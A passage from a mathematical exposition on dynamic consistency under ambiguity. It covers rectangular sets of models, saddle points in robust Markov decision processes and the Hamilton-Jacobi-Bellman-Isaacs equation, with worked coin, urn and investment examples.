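Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, ask which maxmin agents are dynamically consistent. They fix a tree of events that describes what the agent can learn and when. At every point of the tree they impose the Gilboa-Schmeidler axioms, together with dynamic consistency and some routine conditions. These conditions hold exactly when the agent has a closed, convex and *rectangular* set of models and updates each model by Bayes' rule.

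With one piece of news, say heads or tails on the first toss, the definition is short. Let $F$ be heads and $F'$ tails. The set is rectangular if, for any three of its members $m$, $p$ and $p'$, it also contains the model

$$m(F)\,p(\,\cdot\mid F)+m(F')\,p'(\,\cdot\mid F').$$

This model takes the chances of the first toss from $m$, what follows heads from $p$, and what follows tails from $p'$. With more dates, the same must hold at every point of the tree. Nature is then free to choose the probabilities of each next step without regard to its choices elsewhere, so the agent can compute worst cases one step at a time, from the end backwards:

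$$V_t=\min_{m}\int\big[u(c_t)+\beta V_{t+1}\big]\,dm .$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at date $t$, $\beta$ is a discount factor, and $m$ ranges over the models of the next step alone. Dynamic programming uses this property, and robust Markov decision processes have a version of it for states and actions.

The set of mixtures of the two coins is not rectangular. If the first toss is fair, the coins must have equal weights, so the chance of a head after a first head is 0.52. A rectangular set would also have to combine the fair first toss with every chance from 0.4 to 0.6 for the second. Adding all such combinations produces the set in which nature chooses afresh at each toss, which is the smallest convex rectangular set containing the two coins. It is also an example of what Epstein and Schneider call an ambiguous random walk, in which a quantity moves up or down by one unit at each date and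 the agent knows only an interval for the chance of an upward move.

Whether a set of models is rectangular depends on the order in which the agent learns things, and so does the smallest rectangular set containing it. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular and every model gives every observation a positive probability, a decision rule is robust before the data if and only if it is robust after them. The condition is not necessary. They give a set that is not rectangular but with which an agent never regrets a rule chosen after the data.

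### What dynamic consistency costs

In the coin bet, an agent who uses the rectangular set never bets, and so gains nothing from learning. Never betting also does worse than the robust plan under each of the two coins, so an agent who is sure that the coin is one of the two gives up money without any benefit.

Some rectangular sets allow learning. Epstein and Schneider stress that beliefs about the next step can be anything at each point of the tree and may change with what has happened. Suppose the agent gives the 0.6 coin a prior weight between 0.45 and 0.55. After a head, the chance of another lies between 0.510 and 0.529. With the smallest rectangular set built from these beliefs, the agent stakes about 0.02 on the side that came up, for a guarantee of 0.0002. This is a quarter of what the robust plan would guarantee with the same prior weights, but the agent at least carries out what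 it planned.

The enlargement can also contradict things the agent knows. Epstein and Schneider show this with another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Suppose the chance of blue lies between one sixth and one half. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability two thirds, while a bet on "red or green" may win with probability as low as one half, so the agent prefers the bet on blue or green. Then someone announces whether the ball is green. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the worst-case probability of winning is one third for the bet on blue or green and two fifths for the bet on red or green, so the agent now prefers the latter, which violates dynamic consistency.

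The smallest rectangular set removes the violation by reversing the first preference. It contains a model that combines the lowest chance of green, one sixth, with the lowest chance of blue given "not green", one third. In that model, the probability of blue or green is only $\tfrac16+\tfrac56\times\tfrac13=\tfrac49$, although the agent knows that 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green. The bet on red or green still wins with probability at least one half, so the agent now prefers it from the start.

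Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings, and that their model does not suit this urn. They think it does suit problems in which people naturally form beliefs about the next step, as in much of macroeconomics and finance. They also distinguish the set of models that an agent thinks possible from the set that represents its preferences, which may be larger because it includes the effects of backward induction. Without dynamic consistency, an agent's behaviour is undetermined until we specify how it resolves conflicts between its earlier and later preferences. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) goes further and treats dynamic consistency as part of rationality, so a set of models that lacks it needs revising.

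*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives a test of when the enlargement is harmless. In its example, an official decides whether to adopt a policy. The policy's effect in a study was −2 or +2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of the study's effect. The official also believes the average effect in the target population is zero. A signal then gives the correct sign of the study's effect with probability $p$.

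Before the signal, adopting the policy has an expected loss of zero under every model. After a bad signal, the worst case is that harms and benefits both have size 3, and after a good signal, it is that both have size 1. No single model in the official's set gives both worst cases, because an average of zero requires harm and benefit to be equal in size, and each model fixes that size before the signal arrives. The average worst-case loss is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that the signal is right, so it rises with the signal's accuracy and is 0.8 for a signal that is right nine times in ten. If the official must either adopt the policy whatever the signal or reject it whatever the signal, the two choices are equally good judged by the worst case before the signal, but rejecting is better judged by the average of the worst cases after it.

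Lim's theorem covers sets whose models all predict the data equally well. For these sets, updating each model brings in no excluded beliefs exactly when two conditions hold. The agent must be unsure only about how probability is spread among parameters that the data cannot tell apart, and the beliefs allowed about one such group of parameters must not depend on the beliefs held about another. Lim thinks agents should use the worst case after seeing the data only when both conditions hold. The official's belief that the average is zero violates the second condition because it links the two groups.

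### Is it legitimate to keep to the plan?

An agent could also keep the original set and carry out the plan. Hansen and Sargent (2001) defend this position in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, a reply to earlier versions of Epstein and Schneider's argument. Those versions criticised the preferences behind robust control, a method engineers developed for steering systems they cannot model exactly. Hansen and Sargent attribute the inconsistency to stopping a two-player game midway and restarting it with different rules.

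In the coin bet, for example, nature's worst-case choice was the even mixture. After heads, the mixture gives the 0.6 coin a weight of 0.6, and an agent who holds this belief stakes 0.04 as planned. An agent who instead solves the problem again lets nature pick a new mixture after seeing the toss. Hansen and Sargent see little appeal in distorting the probabilities of events that have already happened. Their models give nature a limited budget for departing from a baseline model and carry the remaining budget forward as an extra state variable. With this variable, dynamic programming works and the agent has no reason to depart from the plan.

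They accept that this requires a form of commitment, which they find no less plausible than the alternative. An agent who uses rectangular sets also has to commit in advance to limits on nature's choices at each date. In *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) use the same timing for problems with hidden states. Both players choose once, at the start, and never reconsider.

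Epstein and Schneider object that an agent of this kind cares about things that could have happened but did not. They describe a consumer who makes different choices in two situations with the same wealth and future prices, because prices would have been different in an event that never occurred. Similarly, the coin bettor's stake after heads depends on what the casino would have offered after tails. Suppose the casino takes no bets on the first toss. If it takes bets on the second toss whatever the first result, the robust plan is still to stake 0.04 on the side that came up. If it takes them only after heads, the robust stake is 0, because a bet on heads has negative expected utility under the 0.4 coin, with no bet after tails to make up for it, and a bet on tails has negative expected utility under the 0.6 coin.

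An agent that keeps its plans without changing the set of models generally has to accept this dependence. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) cites work by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff showing that dynamically consistent updating for an arbitrary set of models has to depend on the available options and on past choices. Whether that is a defect depends on the agent's reasons for the plan. The 0.04 was half of a hedge, and it is worth little if the other half was never available. But a saver who looks only at current wealth and prices can reasonably find the dependence odd.

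### When every model may be wrong

Making the set of models rectangular does not work at all in some problems. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2022) consider an agent who has several specific models, called structured models, and suspects that none of them is exactly right. The agent therefore also considers every model that is close to a structured one in Kullback-Leibler divergence. They prove that making this larger set rectangular can remove nearly all the limits on which models it contains.

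The reason lies in how the divergence adds up over time. It counts a distortion of what follows an event in proportion to the probability that the distorted model gives to the event. A model can therefore make an event extremely unlikely and then assume almost anything about what comes after, at little cost in total divergence. The rectangular enlargement takes those extreme beliefs and combines them with a model in which the event has its ordinary probability. For a limit $\varepsilon$ on the divergence and an event of baseline probability $\hat\pi$, Hansen and Sargent show that the enlarged set places no restriction at all on beliefs after the event if

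$$\hat\pi<1-e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose a coin is tossed seven times, with a baseline chance of heads of 0.6 and a divergence limit of 0.05 for the whole sequence. Seven fair tosses have a divergence of $7\times0.0204\approx0.143$, so the agent excludes them. Every remaining model gives an average chance of heads of at least 0.54, so a small stake on heads at each toss has a positive guarantee. But a single fair toss has a divergence of only 0.0204, which is within the limit, so the rectangular enlargement allows a fair coin at every toss and the agent never bets. On the seventh toss, the enlarged set allows every chance of heads from 0 to 1, because any particular sequence of six tosses has a baseline probability of at most 0.047, below the threshold of 0.049.

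In continuous time even this threshold disappears. A very large distortion adds almost nothing to the divergence if it is brief enough, so any rectangular set that contains the neighbourhood must allow such distortions at all times. In the Brownian setting that Hansen and Sargent use, the set therefore contains every model that the baseline does not rule out outright over a finite time, and a maxmin agent who uses it is too cautious for the problem to be interesting.

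Hansen and Sargent judge a worst-case model by a test from the statistician Irving Good, who held that a minimax solution is reasonable only if its least favourable prior is. The even mixture of the two coins passes this test if the agent is sure that the coin is one of them. A coin that is fair at every toss fails, since this agent knows that neither coin is fair. Hansen and Sargent add that a decision that is robust over an enlarged set of models may be *inadmissible* for the original set, meaning that some other decision is at least as good under every original model and better under at least one. Never betting on the two coins, for example, is inadmissible.

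They do not reject rectangular sets in general. If the agent thinks that a parameter may vary from date to date within known limits, the set of structured models is already rectangular, so the enlargement adds nothing. They propose keeping a rectangular set for the structured models and handling the fear that all of them are wrong by penalising distant models instead of setting a limit on distance. The resulting preferences are dynamically consistent and belong to a family called recursive variational preferences.

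*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that if an agent evaluates plans for consumption over time recursively, its aversion to ambiguity must stay the same when every outcome improves by the same amount of utility. If the agent is also averse to uncertainty in the usual sense of liking mixtures, it must have recursive variational preferences, which include maxmin over a rectangular set as a special case.

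## When does dynamic programming find a saddle point?

Rectangular sets let an agent work out worst cases one step at a time, from the last date backwards. But many decision problems have no last date, and the agent's choices affect which situation it faces next. The standard model for such problems with ambiguous probabilities is the *robust Markov decision process*. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that such a process has a saddle point if the set of models is compact, convex and rectangular state by state. If any one of these conditions fails, the max-min and min-max values can differ or a worst-case model may not exist.

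### The process and its return

The process has finitely many states and actions. At each date the agent sees the current state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The process then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$, measured in utility. The model in this setting is the *transition kernel* $P$, the full list of these probabilities. The agent knows only that $P$ belongs to a set $\mathcal P$.

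A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the whole history and may use a coin. Its *discounted return* under $P$ is

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. Nature chooses $P$ once, and the same kernel applies at every date. The lower value is the max-min of $R$ over policies and kernels, and the upper value is the min-max.

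If the agent knows the kernel, it only has to work out how much each state is worth. The best return $v(s)$ from state $s$ satisfies the Bellman equation

$$v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Picking a maximising action in each state gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state. This policy is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the current state, and it needs no coin. The *robust Bellman equation* puts a one-step game against nature in place of the maximum:

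$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $\mathcal P$ is compact, the equation has exactly one solution $v^*$, because applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for $v$ shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. *Value iteration* finds $v^*$ by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. But $v^*$ is the lower value of the original problem only for some sets $\mathcal P$.

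### Rectangular by state, or by state and action

A set of kernels $\mathcal P$ is *s-rectangular* if nature can choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states, so that $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P_s$. Each element of $\mathcal P_s$ gives the transition probabilities for every action in state $s$. The set is *sa-rectangular* if nature can also choose separately for each action, so that $\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{sa}$. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular.

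Suppose an investor faces either a calm or a turbulent market and bets on whether a price will rise or fall. An s-rectangular set allows any combination of odds for the two markets, but within each market the odds are the same whichever way the investor bets. An sa-rectangular set also allows the odds to depend on the bet, so the price can be likely to fall when the investor bets on a rise and likely to rise when the investor bets on a fall. That is a strange belief for a small investor, whose trades don't move prices.

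With Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets, nature can choose different probabilities after every history. In a robust Markov decision process, nature makes the same choice every time the process returns to a state. If an agent bets repeatedly on an urn whose contents stay the same, the resulting set of models is s-rectangular, provided no other state has uncertain probabilities.

### Two doors and an irrational coin

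One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, two actions and a discount factor of $\tfrac12$. We can picture the first state as a waiting room that pays nothing, and the second as the outside, which pays 1 at every date for ever and so is worth 2 on arrival. From the waiting room, the agent can try door A, which opens with probability $p$, or door B, which opens with probability $1-p$. Leaving by door B pays an extra 1 at once. Nature chooses $p$ between 0 and 1.

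Let $v$ be the value of waiting. If a door stays shut, the agent is left with $v/2$ after discounting. Leaving by door A is worth 1, and leaving by door B is worth 2. The one-step game is therefore:

| | $p=1$ | $p=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| try door A | 1 | $v/2$ |
| try door B | $v/2$ | 2 |

Waiting is worth less than 2, so the agent's best choice depends on $p$ and it has to randomise. Trying door A with probability $x$ gives the same payoff in both columns when $x=(2-\tfrac v2)/(3-v)$, and the value of the game is then $(2-\tfrac{v^2}{4})/(3-v)$. The robust Bellman equation sets this equal to $v$:

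$$\tfrac34v^2-3v+2=0,\qquad v^*=2-\tfrac{2}{\sqrt3}\approx0.845 .$$

The other root is above 2, which is more than the agent can ever get. The robust policy tries door A with probability $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.732$ at every date until a door opens. The first four steps of value iteration from 0 give 0.667, 0.810, 0.838 and 0.844.

The whole return of a stationary policy confirms this answer. For any $x$ and $p$ it is

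$$\frac{2\,[\,xp+2(1-x)(1-p)\,]}{1+xp+(1-x)(1-p)} .$$

For a fixed $x$, this ratio is monotone in $p$, so the worst $p$ is 0 or 1. The ratios at these two values are $\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x}$ and $\frac{2x}{1+x}$, which are equal when $x^2+2x-2=0$. At the robust $x$, the return is 0.845 for every $p$.

Nature's best choice is also $p=\sqrt3-1$, which makes the two doors equally good. Always trying door A and always trying door B are then both best replies to the worst-case model, but each guarantees 0 because nature could keep that door shut for ever. Choosing a door with a fair coin guarantees only 0.667. The only robust stationary policy uses an irrational probability, even though all the data in the problem are rational. If the kernel were known, some deterministic policy would always be optimal.

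### Why the one-step games add up

The theorem behind this example requires finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a set $\mathcal P$ that is non-empty, compact, convex and s-rectangular. Grand-Clément proves that the lower and upper values over stationary policies are then equal. The theorem also implies that no policy with memory has a better guarantee, and that one stationary policy is robust from every starting state. A stationary policy has this property exactly when it attains the maximum in the robust Bellman equation at $v^*$ in every state.

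Sion's minimax theorem does not apply to $R$ directly, because the return need not be quasi-convex in the model or quasi-concave in the policy. Suppose the agent wins a prize only by getting through two states, and nature separately chooses the chances $p$ and $q$ of getting through each. The return is then proportional to $pq$. The choices $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14,1)$ both give $pq=\tfrac14$, but the point halfway between them gives about 0.39. The set of kernels with $pq\le\tfrac14$ is therefore not convex, so the return is not quasi-convex in the model.

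With the values $v^*$ held fixed, the one-step payoff in state $s$ has no such products. It is linear in $\pi(s)$ and linear in the probabilities out of $s$, so Sion's theorem gives a saddle point $(\pi^*(s),P^*_s)$ of the game in each state. The agent can always combine its choices $\pi^*(s)$ into one policy. Since the set is s-rectangular, nature can also combine its choices $P^*_s$ into one kernel $P^*$ in $\mathcal P$.

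Now let the agent follow $\pi^*$ against any kernel $P$ in the set. Since $\pi^*(s)$ is optimal in the one-step game,

$$v^*(s)\le\sum_a\pi^*(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^*(s')\big].$$

So playing $\pi^*$ for one step and then collecting $v^*$ is worth at least $v^*$. Applying the inequality again to the $v^*$ on the right shows the same for two steps, and so on for any number of steps $n$. The $v^*$ collected after $n$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, which tends to zero, so the full return of $\pi^*$ is at least $v^*$ against every kernel.

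Against $P^*$, no action is worth more than $v^*(s)$ in any one-step game. Applying this bound repeatedly, as before, shows that no policy, with or without memory, has a return above $v^*$ against $P^*$. Hence $\pi^*$ and $P^*$ are best replies to each other, and the same pair is a saddle point for every starting state.

Only the step that uses Sion's theorem needs convexity. If the agent's policy is fixed and stationary, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its action in state $s$ is a member of $\mathcal P_s$. Dynamic programming solves that problem for any compact s-rectangular set, convex or not.

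### When nature can answer each action separately

In an sa-rectangular set, nature's minimum in the one-step game splits into a separate minimum for each action. The agent then has a list of numbers, one for each action, and maximises a weighted average of them. Putting all the weight on the largest number does this, so the robust Bellman equation becomes

$$v(s)=\max_a\min_{P(s,a)\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

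A saddle point exists for every compact sa-rectangular set, even one that is not convex, and the robust policy does not need to randomise. Nature can pick the worst probabilities for each action without knowing the policy, so it loses nothing by moving first. Grand-Clément uses this to prove that the max-min and min-max values are equal, without a minimax theorem.

In the problem where the agent had to name a colour and the urn's share of red was either 0.4 or 0.6, the lower value was 0.4 and the upper value was 0.6. If nature can choose a different share for each bet, it chooses 0.4 for a bet on red and 0.6 for a bet on black. Either bet then wins with probability 0.4, so both values are 0.4.

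That saddle point depends on beliefs that may be unreasonable, because sa-rectangular sets rule out hedging between two bets that depend on the same unknown. A coin toss between the colours guaranteed 0.5 when the urn had one composition, but it is now worth only 0.4. In the waiting room, an sa-rectangular set would let nature keep both doors shut, and the value would fall from 0.845 to 0.

### Equal values and mutual best replies

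A middle course lets some states share probabilities. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write the probabilities for each state and action as a weighted average of a few *factors* $w_1,\dots,w_r$, each of which is a distribution over the next state:

$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,w_i(s').$$

The agent knows the weights $u^i_{sa}$ but not the factors. The set is *r-rectangular* if nature can choose each factor without regard to the others. For example, if there is one factor and two states, both states have the same unknown distribution over the next state. This set is not s-rectangular, because nature cannot choose a different distribution for each state.

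Goyal and Grand-Clément prove that the max-min and min-max values are equal for compact convex r-rectangular sets of kernels when the reward depends only on the current state and action. Both sides attain their optima, because the kernels and the stationary policies form compact sets and the return is continuous, so equal values imply that some policy and kernel form a saddle point. Goyal and Grand-Clément call the existence of this pair "a stronger result", but here it is equivalent to the equality of the values. Grand-Clément's 2026 notes prove the equivalence for any compact set of kernels. The two values over stationary policies are equal exactly when some policy and kernel are best replies to each other.

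Any robust policy therefore forms a saddle point with any kernel that attains the upper value. Even when a saddle point exists, the robust policy may have to randomise, as the only robust stationary policy does in the waiting room. Goyal and Grand-Clement obtain a deterministic policy for r-rectangular sets because of the factors. Nature chooses each factor $w_i$ to minimise the average of $v^*$ under it, whatever the policy, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its action.

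### One parameter in several states

If a compact convex set of kernels is not s-rectangular, the max-min value can be strictly less than the min-max value. The following problem has eight states and discount factor $\tfrac12$, and one number $p$ between 0 and 1 governs the transitions in four of the states.

The agent makes one decision, at the start, between an upper and a lower path. Each path has two stages:

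- On the upper path, the process passes the first stage with probability $1-p$. The second stage then leads to a large prize with probability $p$ and to a small one otherwise.
- On the lower path, the process passes the first stage with probability $p$. The second stage then leads to the large prize with probability $1-p$ and to the small one otherwise.

The large prize is worth $\tfrac32$ and the small one $\tfrac12$. The process goes to a final state that pays nothing after failing the first stage or paying its prize. The eight states are the start, two stages on each path, the two prizes and the final state.

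A prize arrives three dates after the start, so discounting multiplies it by $\tfrac18$. The returns of the two paths are

$$U(p)=\tfrac18(1-p)\big(\tfrac12+p\big),\qquad L(p)=\tfrac18\,p\,\big(\tfrac32-p\big).$$

In units of $\tfrac1{128}$:

| $p$ | Upper path | Lower path | Better path | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
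| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

A stationary policy is a probability $x$ of taking the upper path. It returns $\tfrac{x}{16}$ if $p=0$ and $\tfrac{1-x}{16}$ if $p=1$. The smaller of these is at most $\tfrac1{32}$, so no policy guarantees more than that. The fair coin returns $\tfrac18\big(\tfrac14+p(1-p)\big)$, which is never below $\tfrac1{32}$. The max-min is therefore $\tfrac1{32}$.

If nature moves first, the agent takes the better path. The return of the upper path can also be written as $\tfrac18\big(\tfrac12+p(\tfrac12-p)\big)$, which is at least $\tfrac1{16}$ when $p\le\tfrac12$. By symmetry, the lower path returns at least $\tfrac1{16}$ when $p\ge\tfrac12$. Nature can limit the agent to $\tfrac1{16}$ by choosing $p=0$, $\tfrac12$ or $1$, so the min-max is $\tfrac1{16}$, twice the max-min.

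These are the values over stationary policies. Memory does not help in this problem because the agent decides only once, but in other problems a policy with memory can guarantee more than any stationary policy.

The kernels form a straight line segment, since every transition probability is linear in $p$. But the probability of a path through the states is a product of two transition probabilities, so the distributions over paths form a curve, as they did for two draws from one urn. An even mixture of the path distributions for $p=0$ and $p=1$ therefore differs from the path distribution for $p=\tfrac12$. Under the mixture, a process that passes the first stage always gets the small prize, whereas under $p=\tfrac12$ it gets the large prize half the time. If nature could use the even mixture, either path would return $\tfrac1{32}$, and the mixture and the fair coin would form a saddle point.

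Enlarging the set until it is s-rectangular also closes the gap, but leaves the agent worse off. Nature could then choose $p=1$ on the first stage of the upper path and $p=0$ on the first stage of the lower one, so no prize would ever be won and both values would be 0.

### Sets with holes, and policies with memory

If an s-rectangular set is not convex, an optimal policy may need memory. The following repeated urn bet is adapted from an example by Grand-Clément. At dates 0, 2, 4 and so on, the agent guesses the colour of a ball drawn with replacement from the same urn. A correct guess pays 1 at the next date and a wrong one pays nothing. The urn is either all red or all black, and the discount factor is $\tfrac12$.

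An agent who always guessed correctly would get a return of $\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\dots=\tfrac23$. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin for every guess and guarantees half of that, $\tfrac13$. A policy with memory can toss a coin for the first guess only. The result of that guess reveals the colour, so every later guess is correct, and the policy guarantees $\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac13\big)=\tfrac5{12}$.

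| Possible shares of red | Best stationary guarantee | Best guarantee with memory | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac5{12}$ | $\tfrac23$ |
| anything from 0 to 1 | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ |

In the second row the set is convex, and the half-red urn is the worst case. Earlier draws from that urn give the agent no useful information about the next one, so memory has no value. A stationary policy can therefore be robust even though nature must always use the same urn.

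Adding the urns in between does not change what any stationary policy guarantees, but it lowers what an agent with memory can guarantee from $\tfrac5{12}$ to $\tfrac13$. If nature instead chose between the two original urns by a single fair coin toss at the start, the upper value would fall from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac5{12}$, and this mixture would form a saddle point with the policy with memory. So for a non-convex set, the robust Bellman equation gives the best stationary policy, but a policy with memory may guarantee more.

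### Which sets suit dynamic programming for every reward

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are compatible with dynamic programming when evaluating a given policy. They call a set compatible if a fixed-point equation gives the worst-case return of stationary policies in all generality, including when the reward depends on the next state.

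Grand-Clément's notes extend the result to the choice of a policy, assuming finitely many states and actions and a compact $\mathcal P$. The solution $v^*$ of the robust Bellman equation gives the max-min over all policies, with nature choosing from the convex hull of $\mathcal P$, for every reward function, starting-state distribution and discount factor in $[0,1)$ if and only if that convex hull is s-rectangular. A similar theorem links the version of the equation without randomised actions to sa-rectangular sets.

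The condition uses the convex hull because some kernels never change nature's minimum payoff. Suppose there are two states and nature picks one number for each. The four pairs of zeros and ones form an s-rectangular set. Adding the pair $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ makes the set no longer s-rectangular, since $(0,\tfrac12)$ is missing. But the new pair is the centre of the square formed by the other four, so it is never the only minimiser of a linear payoff.

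The crucial condition in the proof is *simultaneous solvability*, which requires that, whatever the payoffs, one kernel in the set is worst in every state at once. It fails when two states share a parameter that affects their payoffs in opposite ways. Suppose the same coin, with an unknown chance of heads $p$, decides the next state from each of two states. The agent earns 1 on heads in the first state and 1 on tails in the second. Only the first reward counts, and the agent starts in either state with equal probability. Its expected reward is $\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$ for every $p$. The robust Bellman equation uses $p=0$ in the first state and $p=1$ in the second, so it gives 0.

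The rewards in this example depend on the next state. If they depended only on the current state and action, nature's best choice from both states would be to make a move to the worse state more likely, and a single $p$ would do this for both. This is why r-rectangular sets work under that restriction on rewards and fail without it. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that, under the restriction, evaluating a policy over an r-rectangular set gives the same answer as evaluating it over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the r-rectangular one. This is awkward because r-rectangular sets were supposed to make robust policies less cautious. In their experiments, Goyal and Grand-Clement found that an r-rectangular set gave better worst-case and average results than an s-rectangular one. The two findings can both be true, because an s-rectangular set built directly from the data may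 be larger than the smallest one containing the r-rectangular set.

Outside rectangular sets, the robust policy can also depend on where the agent starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, again with only the first reward counting, there are two states, and $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. In the first state, the average reward is $1-p$ if the agent acts sensibly. In the second, the agent can refuse a bet and get 0, or accept it and get $2p-1$ on average. An agent who starts in the second state should refuse, because $p$ might be 0. An agent who is equally likely to start in either state should accept half the time, because the bet's average reward rises with $p$ while the first state's falls. That policy guarantees $\tfrac14$, while always refusing guarantees 0. For compact convex sets with at least two states and two actions, Grand-Clément proves that if every choice of rewards and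 discount factor has a policy that is robust from every start, then the set is s-rectangular.

These theorems cover all rewards at once, but a particular investor has only one utility function, so that investor's problem may still have a saddle point when the set isn't rectangular. For example, in the bet on two tosses of one coin, the chance of heads was any fixed number from 0.4 to 0.6, and the problem had a saddle point in which the bettor never bet. Without rectangularity, though, the investor has no guarantee that solving the problem state by state will find the robust policy.

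### The cost of a set that isn't rectangular

Without rectangularity, even the worst-case return of a given policy can be hard to compute. Grand-Clément proves that deciding whether it is below a given number is NP-hard for general compact convex sets, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, uses a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip can visit every point in a network exactly once.

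Let the states be $n$ places and the transitions follow the roads between them. The agent has no choices to make, and earns 1 whenever the process is at the starting place. Nature picks the probabilities, but the chances of arriving at each place must add up to 1, as the chances of leaving it do. This condition links the states, and it implies that the process returns to the start within $n$ steps on average. Nature wants the returns to be as late as possible. Because of discounting, an irregular return time costs nature more than a regular one, so the return to the agent is at least

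$$1+\gamma^n+\gamma^{2n}+\dots=\frac1{1-\gamma^n}.$$

With four places and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, this bound is $\tfrac{16}{15}$. Nature can reach the bound only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps, which requires a round trip that visits each of the $n$ places once. So anyone who could compute worst cases quickly could also quickly determine whether such a trip exists.

The result covers convex sets in general, and particular non-rectangular sets may be easier. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study kernels within a fixed total distance of an estimate, so a larger error in one state means smaller errors are allowed in others. They argue that another hardness proof, which uses many separate linear constraints, does not carry over to a set with a single limit on distance. This does not show that the problem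 is easy. Their method finds the worst-case return by bisection, and each step requires solving another optimisation problem, which they solve approximately when the distance is Euclidean.

Such sets are attractive because rectangular ones include many unlikely kernels. The smallest rectangular set around a ball has corners where every estimate is wrong by the maximum at once, and Kumar and colleagues show that the ball's share of this set's volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. Their "dual formulation" is a formula for the max-min, but it does not establish that the max-min equals the min-max. An agent who uses these sets can therefore have a good guarantee but no worst-case model to which the robust policy is a best reply.

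## How does the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman-Isaacs equation decide the matter in continuous time?

In a robust Markov decision process with a compact, convex and s-rectangular set of models, the saddle points of the one-step games combine into a saddle point of the whole problem. The same argument works for an investor who can trade at any moment if the steps shrink to instants. The robust Bellman equation then becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman-Isaacs (HJBI) equation, and the game to examine is the one the investor and nature play at a single instant.

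### An investor who doubts both drift and volatility

In Robert Merton's classic investment problem, an investor divides wealth between a bank account and a stock. Over a short time $dt$ the stock returns $\mu\,dt+\sigma\,dW$. Here $\mu$ is the *drift*, the average return per year, $\sigma$ is the *volatility*, which sets the size of the random movements, and $W$ is a Brownian motion, whose change over $dt$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $dt$. Let the interest rate be zero. If the investor keeps a share $\pi$ of wealth in the stock, wealth $X$ follows

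$$dX=X\pi\,(\mu\,dt+\sigma\,dW).$$

The share may exceed 1, which means borrowing to buy stock, or be negative, which means selling stock short. An investor with logarithmic utility who knows the drift and the volatility holds the share $\mu/\sigma^2$ at all times.

Now suppose the investor knows only that the pair $(\mu,\sigma)$ lies in some set $K$. At each instant nature picks a pair from $K$, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Each rule for making these choices gives one model of the whole price path. The set of these models is rectangular, because a choice at one instant does not restrict the choices at others.

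### The equation and its two versions

Let $V(t,x)$ be the highest expected utility of final wealth that the investor can guarantee from time $t$ on, starting with wealth $x$. Dynamic programming treats the next short interval as a small game in which the payoff is $V$ at the end of the interval:

$$V(t,x)=\max_{\pi}\min_{(\mu,\sigma)\in K}\mathbb E\big[V(t+dt,\,X_{t+dt})\big].$$

Over the interval, wealth changes by $\pi\mu x\,dt$ on average, with variance $\pi^2\sigma^2x^2\,dt$. Expanding $V$ to first order in time and second order in wealth gives

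$$\mathbb E\big[V(t+dt,X_{t+dt})\big]\approx V+\Big(V_t+\pi\mu\,xV_x+\tfrac12\pi^2\sigma^2x^2V_{xx}\Big)dt,$$

where the subscripts denote derivatives. The terms left out are negligible next to $dt$. Subtracting $V$ from both sides and dividing by $dt$ leaves the *lower* HJBI equation,

$$V_t+\max_{\pi}\min_{(\mu,\sigma)\in K}\Big[\pi\mu\,xV_x+\tfrac12\pi^2\sigma^2x^2V_{xx}\Big]=0,$$

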